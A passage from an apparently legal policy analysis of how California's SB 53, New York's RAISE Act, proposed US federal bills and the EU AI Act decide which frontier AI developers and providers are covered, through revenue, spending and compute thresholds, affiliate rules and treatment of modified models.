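California's earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. SB 53 at one stage had a revenue threshold of $100 million, which an amendment raised to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", alongside the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

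The committee justified the two tiers as a way to put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic reporting for everyone above the compute threshold. This reason supports having a revenue test but doesn't explain the $500 million figure. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million moved every lab whose group earned between those amounts into the lighter tier.

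New York first based its thresholds on compute spending. An early text of the RAISE bill on the New York State Senate's site set a minimum compute cost of $100 million for a frontier model. According to Cooley, the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 also defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on at least one frontier model. The 2026 amendment replaced this developer test with California's revenue test and, according to the bill text on the Senate's site, adopted California's definition of "affiliate".

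The change matters most for labs like the independent one with $4 billion. If it had spent $139 million on one frontier training run, it would have been a large developer under New York's original act. Under the amended act, it is an ordinary frontier developer until its revenue passes $500 million.

The amendment also removed a weakness in the old test. If the price of renting a chip fell from $2 an hour to $1, the same run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, and the resulting model would no longer be a frontier model under the original act, even though its capabilities would be the same. The current definition has no cost figure, so falling prices can't take a model out of it. They can increase the number of models covered, because more companies can afford a run above the threshold.

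### Revenue, research spending or compute

Revenue is a useful test mainly because it is easy to measure. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and nobody has to decide which engineers were working on AI. It also gives some indication of whether a company can afford lawyers, safety staff and penalties. A start-up that trains a frontier model with borrowed money has fewer duties until it has substantial revenue.

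The main disadvantage of a revenue test is that much of the risk arises before a company sells anything. A lab can train a dangerous model, use it internally and have its weights stolen without ever having a customer. The state laws require large frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, but labs that only use their models internally are the most likely to have too little revenue for that duty to apply.

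A lab below the $500 million revenue threshold still has to report critical safety incidents, which defenders of the revenue test can cite in its favor. But the penalty sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover a smaller developer that fails to report, which weakens that defense. Defenders can also argue that successful labs soon pass $500 million, but how soon depends on when a lab chooses to start selling.

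The protection for start-ups may not matter much either. At the prices used above, a single frontier training run costs at least $139 million, so the compute threshold already excludes most small businesses. The revenue test then mainly separates companies funded by customers from companies funded by investors. If training becomes much cheaper, small companies will be able to cross the compute threshold, and the case for protecting them will be stronger.

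In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed making spending the main test. They argued that whether the law applies to a company should depend more on the company's characteristics than on those of any one model. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggested variants based on spending on computing power alone.

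Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case criticizes the use of training compute as a threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and was probably trained with far less than 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better when given more computing power to work through a question, which training compute doesn't measure. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. They ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run after a failure. California and New York could answer such questions differently even though their definitions are identical, so a model could be a frontier model in one state but not the other.

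They also point to risks that come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm or vet its staff, and rules about particular models would not cover either failure. It makes sense to address such risks by regulating the company, as American law often does with banks and insurers.

The state laws combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a mixed design of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step, although their examples use spending rather than revenue. The combined test keeps the weaknesses of the compute test. A group with revenues of $50 billion has no duties under either state law if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it runs thousands of copies of that model at once.

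Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators can already deal with groups that divide themselves up to avoid a test based on companies. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil", which means holding owners responsible for a company whose separate status they have abused. In labour law, the integrated enterprise test treats several companies as one employer if they share, for example, management and control over staff. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. The affiliate clause makes the state's job easier because the state has to show only control, not abuse or shared management. But the clause pools only revenue, so it does not help when two sister companies split a training run between them.

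The authors worry more about another objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, in which case a high spending threshold would miss many of the companies that matter. They concede this but say the largest developers would still pose risks of their own that justify separate rules. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. He nevertheless signed SB 53, which has both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

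Spending is also hard to measure. Ball's draft bill sets a threshold of $1 billion over a rolling 36 months, counting affiliates. That averages about $333 million a year, much lower than the figure in the Carnegie paper. The bill has no compute threshold, so it could cover a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. It counts expenditures recognised under standard American accounting rules if they are "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, and excludes general overheads.

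Suppose a lab buys $1.2 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years in its accounts. After three years it has recorded $600 million as an expense. Under a spending test, the lab could argue that only the $600 million counts, while a regulator could argue that the whole purchase does. A company that used the same chips for both research and serving customers would also have to decide which was the main use. A revenue test avoids these arguments, but it ignores the purchase altogether.

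### Proposed changes

Goodwin lists what California's Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of SB 53's definitions, including thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry and academics, and how easily companies and outsiders can determine whether the law covers a company. Revenue is fairly easy for both to determine, at least for listed companies. But the review is also meant to keep the law's stricter tier focused on "well-resourced" frontier developers, and a lab with $4 billion in the bank is well resourced even if its revenue is low. The department could therefore recommend adding a spending or funding test to the revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that it might also recommend criteria based on what models can do.

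In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. The aim is to include well-funded companies that have not yet released products, which the $500 million revenue test leaves in the class with lighter duties. Covered developers would have new duties, including quarterly reports on how much of their AI research is automated and evaluations by state-licensed examiners. The bill would return New York to a spending test, with a threshold ten times the $100 million total in its original act.

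Congress may replace both states' thresholds. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override, but only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

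The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses both revenue and spending thresholds. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill counts money paid or incurred regardless of its accounting treatment, so all $1.2 billion of the chip purchase would count at once. It also counts spending on security and evaluation.

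The table compares the tests for two labs that each have a frontier model. LabCo's group had $3 billion in revenue last year and has spent $600 million on AI over three years. The independent lab had $20 million in revenue last year and $35 million over three years, and has spent $2.5 billion on AI in that time.

| Test | LabCo | Independent lab |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act: revenue above $500 million | Covered as large | Not large |
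| Ball's draft: $1 billion of research spending over 36 months | Not covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act 2.0: more than $1 billion of development spending over three years | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending over 36 months | Not large | Not large |

The independent lab has spent two and a half times the amount required for the federal bill's stricter classes, but it falls outside them because its revenue is too low. By requiring both spending and revenue, the bill would exclude the kind of company that RAISE Act 2.0 was written to cover. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the stricter classes to such a lab.

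The FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" is also flawed because each part requires control through an intermediary, while both state laws cover control "directly or indirectly". Under a literal reading, ParentCo would not be LabCo's affiliate if it owned LabCo's shares directly, but would be if it owned them through a holding company. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably try to read the definition more sensibly.

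## The EU test: who develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the definition in Article 3(3), which covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model or commissions one, and who puts it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark", even at no charge. The Act has no revenue threshold for these models, and the definition doesn't mention affiliates. The EU test depends mainly on the release, while the state laws' test depends on the training run, so a lab that trains a huge model and keeps it for its own research is a frontier developer in California but has no provider duties in the EU.

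### The two parts of the definition

The first part of the definition is about where the model came from and the second is about its release, but the grammar leaves some doubt about how they fit together. On one reading, the words about release and branding apply only to a company that has someone else develop a model, so a company that develops a model itself is a provider whatever name the model carries. On either reading, the Act does not cover a developer that releases nothing in the EU, because Article 2 applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The doubt matters more for a lab whose customers sell its model under their own brands.

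The definition also covers public authorities, agencies and other bodies, so a government laboratory could be a provider under the EU Act. New York's definition of "person" leaves such laboratories out, and it is uncertain whether California's law covers them.

The definition of a provider doesn't mention affiliates, so ParentCo does not become a provider by owning LabCo, and ParentCo's revenue doesn't affect how LabCo is classified. Group turnover might still affect the size of a fine.

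The model must also be general-purpose. The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 training operations applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video, and is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose if it can do nothing else well. A model below the threshold could still qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

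Suppose a start-up in Toronto trains a text model on a broad range of web pages with 10^24 operations and sells access to it in Spain under its own brand. The run would have cost about $1.4 million at the chip prices used earlier, and the start-up's revenue last year was €2 million. The Commission gives a text model of this size as an example of one likely to be in scope, so the start-up is a provider. Neither state law covers it, because their threshold is 100 times higher. The maximum fine is €15 million, more than seven times its annual revenue, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

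A lab that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, sells it under its own name in California, New York and Germany, and earned $3 billion last year is in the stricter class under all three laws. It is a large frontier developer in California, will be one in New York when the RAISE Act takes effect, and is the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU. If it had earned only $20 million, it would be in the lighter class in both states but still in the stricter one in the EU.

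The EU can make exceptions to its compute threshold for individual models, while the state laws have no procedure for doing so. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

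The Commission has also answered one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about counting compute. The computing power a lab uses to generate private training data with another model counts toward the 10^25 threshold, even for samples the lab throws away. A lab that spends 9 × 10^24 operations on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating such data has therefore crossed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Computing power used for safety tests doesn't count.

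### Placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, for money or for free. A lab can do this by selling access over the internet, offering the model for download, or copying it onto a customer's machines.

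A company can also place a model on the market without offering it separately. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the product built around it, such as a chatbot. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a provider that puts its own model into its own system and makes the system available has also placed the model on the market. If LabCo's only product is a free chatbot, LabCo becomes a provider when it opens the chatbot to users in the EU.

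A model is placed on the market only when it is first supplied. If LabCo sells access to a bank in Paris on 1 March and launches a chatbot with the same model on 1 June, it placed the model on the market on 1 March. The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, including after further training by its provider, so LabCo would not place a new model on the market by updating it in September, but it would have to keep its documentation up to date. The state laws, by contrast, require a separate transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model.

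The Commission's most debatable example of placing a model on the market is internal use. It considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If an insurer trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide claims from Italian customers, then on the Commission's view the insurer has placed the model on the market, even if nobody outside the company has ever had access to it.

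The insurer could reply that Article 3(10) requires a supply, and that a company doesn't supply a model by using it in its own offices. The model also carries no name or trademark that customers see. The Commission can point to recital 97, but recitals only help interpret an EU law and cannot override its articles. The insurer has a reasonable case. A lab that uses an unreleased model purely for research is safe under either reading, but one that relies on such a model to run its European chatbot may not be.

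### The Commission's examples

The European Commission identifies the provider in several arrangements between companies. The table adds who would likely count as the frontier developer under the state laws, assuming that the model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and that the RAISE Act is in force and applies.

| Arrangement | Provider in the EU | Frontier developer in the states |
|---|---|---|
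| A lab builds a model for an insurer, which releases it under the insurer's name | The insurer | The lab; the insurer only if it directed the run |
| A lab uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts | The lab | The lab |
| A consortium has a model developed by several organisations and releases it | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium | In New York, the members as a group; in California, probably the same |
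| A lab supplies its model to a company in the EU, which builds it into a product | The lab | The lab |
| A lab supplies its model outside the EU to a company that sells a product containing it in the EU | The lab, unless it excluded the EU | The lab |
| The same, but the lab clearly excluded the EU | The company selling the product | The lab |

The repository example protects sites such as Hugging Face, which host many models made by other people. Without it, a host would have to document training runs it knew nothing about.

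In the consortium example, the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, and it doesn't explain how it would collect a fine from a consortium with no legal existence or assets of its own. But the EU test avoids the problem that arises under the state laws when LabCo and LabTwo split a training run, because the provider's duties don't depend on how much of the total compute each company used.

A company that builds someone else's model into a product may have its own duties as the provider of an AI system, separate from the duties for models. A Dutch firm that builds a legal research tool on LabCo's model might have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but it wouldn't have to publish a summary of LabCo's training data. If the firm also retrains the model, it may become the provider of the modified version, but usually only when the retraining uses more than a third of the original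 training compute.

### When the maker excludes the EU

A lab can become a provider without dealing with anyone in Europe. Suppose LabCo supplies its model to an American company that makes translation headsets, and the company starts selling them in Belgium. The European Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and LabCo to be its provider.

LabCo can avoid this by excluding the distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both the model and products that contain it. If the headset company sells in Belgium anyway, it becomes the provider of the model.

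Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, withholds rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, but makes an exception for end users of products that contain them. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into a product and sell it to Europeans, so this restriction alone would not meet the Commission's test. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models comes much closer to meeting it, because it excludes the EU entirely and forbids use there.

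The Commission justifies the rule by saying that every general-purpose model in use in the EU should comply with the Act. If LabCo could exclude the EU and the headset company had no duties for the model either, nobody would be responsible for it. However, the rule is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3). The headset company bought a finished model and neither developed it nor had it developed, so under the article's plain wording it isn't a provider, whatever it does in Belgium.

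The rule would also require the headset company to describe training data it has never seen and, for a systemic-risk model, to assess and reduce risks, possibly without access to the model's weights. In practice it would need help from LabCo, which has already said that it wants nothing to do with the EU. The headset company would probably stay out of the EU or use a different model.

It probably couldn't rely on the Act's lighter rules for open-source models either. The Commission requires a free and open-source licence to let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and a licence that excludes a whole region doesn't do that.

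The rule also has a gap, because it covers a company that builds the excluded model into a system but not one that only hosts the model and sells European developers access to it. The Commission would presumably treat the host as the provider too, but the same objection from Article 3(3) would apply.

### Commissioned and rebranded models

An insurer that has an outside lab develop a model and then sells it under the insurer's own brand is the provider under the EU AI Act, even if none of its staff has ever trained a model. If training took 2 × 10^26 operations, the insurer has the full set of duties for systemic-risk models. The California and New York laws would probably cover only the lab, not the insurer.

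The result is different if the lab had already built the model and now lets a phone company rebrand and sell it as "PhoneMind". The phone company put its name on the model but didn't have it developed. The European Commission treats a lab as the provider if it develops a model and first supplies it to another company in the EU, whatever brand appears on the final product. The lab therefore remains the provider of the model, and the phone company is at most the provider of the system built on it.

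The two rules can conflict when a lab builds a model to order, because the lab also develops the model and hands it to another company. The Commission's wording suggests that the answer depends on whether the lab develops the model on the customer's behalf, as in its example of a commissioned model. Relevant evidence would include who set the specification, who paid for the training, who owns the weights and whether the lab may sell the same model to others. The phone company is the provider if it ordered PhoneMind, owns it and has exclusive rights to it, but the lab is the provider if it sells the same model to five other companies under five other names.

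Apple's arrangement with Google for Siri is harder to classify because the companies have described it in different ways. In a joint statement in January, published by Google (2026), they said the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that they did not disclose the financial terms. The statement suggests that Google would supply a model and Apple would adapt it.

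Apple emphasized its own work more when it introduced the new assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. In a research post quoted in MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, it described a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple's Subramanya said the company had trained the models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Refining them this way would be a form of distillation. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google offers to its own customers.

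These statements fit at least three arrangements. Apple may have developed the models itself, using Gemini's outputs as training data, or it may have had Google develop them to order. Apple is the provider in both cases, because it releases the models under its own name. Alternatively, Google may have given Apple an existing Gemini model that Apple then trained further. Google would then be the provider of the original model, and Apple would become the provider of its own version only if it had changed the model enough.

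Apple also wrote in its research post that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). The phrase doesn't establish who trained that foundation, which matters most. On the public evidence, Apple is more likely than Google to be the provider, since "custom-built" fits the first two arrangements better than the third. But the January statement is evidence against this, and the contract could settle the question either way.

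The Siri case also shows how little it takes to place a model on the market. Apple is withholding Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side blames the other. In early October the assistant was still missing from European iPhones, and van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026) cites a Bloomberg journalist's estimate that the delay would last about five more months at best.

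However, Apple promises Siri AI to EU users on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset in its press release *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. One type of device is enough for the AI Act, so once Apple offers Siri AI on a Mac in the EU, the models behind it are on the market there. A model that runs only on the iPhone would not be on the EU market unless Apple released it there in some other way.

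### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a model on the market. The Toronto start-up would need one before its first sale in Spain, as would a non-EU company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model. A provider of a free and open-source model is exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

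Under Article 54, the provider gives the representative a written mandate to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answer requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the provider, so that it has someone to deal with inside the EU.

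The representative acts on the provider's behalf but isn't itself the provider, because it doesn't develop the model, have it developed or release it under its own name. The fines in Article 101 apply to providers, so if the start-up appoints a law firm in Dublin and then publishes no training-data summary, the Commission would fine the start-up. But if the law firm believes that the start-up is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

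A group can appoint one of its own companies as its representative. If LabCo is in Texas and ParentCo also owns a company in Ireland, the Irish company can be LabCo's representative without becoming a provider. If the Irish company also sells the model, its status depends on what it does as a seller.

The requirement to appoint a representative is hard to reconcile with the rule on exclusion. When the headset company starts selling in Belgium, LabCo may become a provider without knowing it, and by then it will have missed the deadline for appointing a representative. A lab outside the EU that supplies models to other companies should therefore either expressly exclude the EU or appoint a representative early.

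### Who can overrule the Commission

The European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. A company that disagrees with the guidelines can follow its own reading of the Act, but it risks a fine and a long court case.

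The guidelines limit the Commission more than they limit companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published rules of practice in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company that hosts other people's models could therefore rely on the guidelines' repository example if the Commission tried to fine it as a provider.

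A company can challenge a fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A national court applying the Act in a dispute between two companies can also ask the Court of Justice what "provider" means. The rules on internal use and exclusion are probably the most vulnerable to challenge, because both go beyond the words of Article 3.

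The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes new draft guidelines, but they cover other parts of the Act, namely which AI systems are high-risk and what companies must tell users.

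The EU's legislature amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans systems that make sexual deepfakes, among other changes. It does not change the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", the duties in Articles 53 to 55, or the thresholds for systemic risk.

One amendment refers to company groups. The AI Office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. It now also supervises most systems where the model and the system come from different providers "forming part of the same undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) attributes the addition to the Council, which represents the member states'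 governments, and notes that the Commission's proposal covered only cases where a single provider developed both.

The amendment determines which authority supervises a system, not who the provider of a model is. But its wording implies that two companies in one group can be separate providers, which supports applying Article 3(3) to each company individually. The legislature also could have added the word "undertaking" to the definition of a provider but chose not to.

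## Companies that modify another company's model

A company that only builds a product on another company's model usually has none of the duties that apply to the model itself, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law the same way. Companies that train the model further are harder to classify. The European Commission has a numerical test for them, while the state laws have a clause on counting compute that can be read in two very different ways.

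### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. Recital 97 says only that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". A downstream modifier is a company that changes another provider's model and isn't acting on that provider's behalf. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25.

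The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would work the same way for small and large models. Training compute is estimated at six operations per parameter for each token, so when a company trains all of a model's parameters further, the number of parameters cancels out and only the ratio of new training data to old matters. If LabCo trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier reaches the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens, whether the model has ten billion parameters or a trillion.

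Many providers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold: one third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't. The fixed threshold can change the result, so modifiers have a good reason to ask the original provider for the figure. For example, a company that adds 10^25 operations to LabCo's 2 × 10^26 model is far below the usual threshold if LabCo has published its figure, but at three times the fixed one if LabCo has kept the figure secret and the company can't estimate it.

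Even a published figure may be rough, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. If LabCo's figure of 2 × 10^26 is off by up to that much, the true threshold could be between about 4.7 × 10^25 and 8.7 × 10^25. A modifier that has added 7 × 10^25 operations can't be sure whether it has crossed the threshold.

It isn't always clear who has modified a model. Some labs let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The Commission would decide case by case whether the lab or the customer is the modifier, and it suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. The modifier can also be unclear when a sister company of the original provider makes the changes, since it may be acting for the provider.

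Under recital 109, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification. Its technical documentation has to cover what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-data summary have to cover the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative.

The duties are heavier when the original is a systemic-risk model. If the modifier crosses the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also a systemic-risk model. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification, which is sensible because nobody can assess the risk of a modification without looking at the whole model.

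### The April 2025 draft

The European Commission initially proposed fixed thresholds in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. A modifier would have become a provider after using about 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the figure the draft used to identify general-purpose models. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier would have had the stricter duties after about 3 × 10^24 operations. For LabCo's model, that is 1.5 percent of the original compute.

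A fixed threshold is stricter for larger models because training them takes more compute per token. With 3 × 10^21 operations, a company can train a model with one billion parameters on 500 billion more tokens, but a model with 100 billion parameters on only five billion. The final rule removes this difference. It also covers fewer modifications, since a third of any training compute above 10^25 operations is more than the draft's threshold of about 3 × 10^24.

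The draft also put a modifier in the stricter class if it knew the original model's compute and its additions took the total past 10^25 operations. The final guidelines omit this rule, so it's possible that nobody has to assess the systemic risk of some models above that threshold. For example, if a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company doesn't meet the test for becoming a provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the original developer isn't responsible for another company's changes. This gap exists only for originals trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Even then, the Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

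Successive changes by different companies are a bigger problem. If three unconnected companies in turn each add 5 × 10^25 operations to LabCo's model, none of them crosses the threshold, although together they add compute equal to 75 percent of the original. The Commission would presumably add the three changes together if one company made them all, but the guidelines don't address either case.

### Whose compute counts in California and New York

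In both state laws, the compute total includes "computing for the original training run" and for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (quoted from AGORA's copy of SB 53). The clause doesn't specify whether a company that starts from someone else's model must count the original run.

Under a cumulative reading, a company that modifies a model must also count the operations used to train the original. Anyone who fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would therefore become a frontier developer, however little computation they add. Fine-tuning with 10^20 operations would cost about $139 at the chip prices used earlier and take three days on one rented chip, so even a hobbyist could become a frontier developer. Under an own-compute reading, a company that modifies a model counts only the operations it used itself, and becomes a frontier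 developer only if they exceed 10^26.

The text gives the cumulative reading some support. The clause includes the original training run and does not require that the same company performed it. "A preceding foundation model" is also a strange way to describe a developer's own unfinished work, and a much better description of a model that someone else has already released. The definition of a frontier developer requires enough compute to meet "the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications include the rule that the original run counts.

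The own-compute reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute. A company that used 10^23 operations to fine-tune a model has not used 10^26, though the original lab has. The quoted words identify who must have used the compute, and the technical specifications after them set the amount. If training a model whose total exceeds 10^26 were enough, "has used" would add nothing once the model was finished. Supporters of the cumulative reading can reply that the phrase is there mainly for "intends to use", which covers runs still in progress.

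The legislature's stated aims favour the own-compute reading. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as those who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", a description that does not fit a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model very well.

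The vetoed SB 1047 would have expressly covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, it would have treated the result as a derivative of the original model and required the original developer to take the risks of derivatives into account. An amended version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have required a new state division to issue regulations every year updating the bill's definitions.

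Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that modifies another company's model probably has to meet the ordinary threshold with its own compute. If the original model's training compute also counted, SB 53 would cover far more modifiers than SB 1047 did, but the committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

Most summaries of the clause by law firms and policy groups leave the question open. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts the original run and later modifications "applied to the model", omitting the statute's reference to the developer. Davis Polk does much the same. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* refers to the compute used "to train, fine-tune, or modify the model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison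 Chart* (2025) describes the count as "cumulative". These descriptions are accurate for a lab that keeps training its own model, but a company using them to classify a modified model could easily conclude that the original run always counts.

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) leans towards the cumulative reading. Its example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business is holiday rentals. Airbnb's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer. Alibaba didn't disclose Qwen's training compute, so Airbnb might not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

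Curl also sees a danger in the opposite reading, under which companies such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Harvey, which makes legal software, could fine-tune open-weight models to near-frontier ability and stay outside the law. He suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. His argument is about the definition of a frontier model, and he doesn't discuss SB 53's requirement that the developer "has used" the compute. That requirement already excludes Airbnb.

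Counting only the compute a company used itself is the better reading in both states, but it leaves a gap. Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model because the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but it has no frontier developer because neither company used more than 10^26 operations. New York's rule on groups acting in concert would help only if the two companies had worked together, and downloading a published model doesn't count as that.

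If a company is already a frontier developer because of its own model, both laws require it to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". They don't limit this to models that the company trained itself, so if LabCo substantially modifies a rival's frontier model and sells the result, it probably has to publish a report, however little compute the modification took.

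It is also unclear who must report an incident involving a modified model. A frontier developer must report incidents that pertain to "its frontier models", but a lab could argue that a copy someone else has retrained is no longer its own. New York's negotiators evidently considered modified models. Hochul's memo on signing the original act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to a frontier developer's incident reports about a modified frontier model.

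Curl assumes that California's Department of Technology can update the definitions, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. It took public comments on all three definitions until the end of May 2026. Among other criteria, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it. Under the cumulative reading, this is hard to tell whenever the original lab hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

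### Four modifications of one model

The table shows how the tests apply to a model that LabCo trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another company then modified. In this example, the modifier has no other frontier model and releases the modified model under its own name in the EU, California and New York, and the RAISE Act is in force. California and New York share a column for each reading because the relevant wording of their laws is the same.

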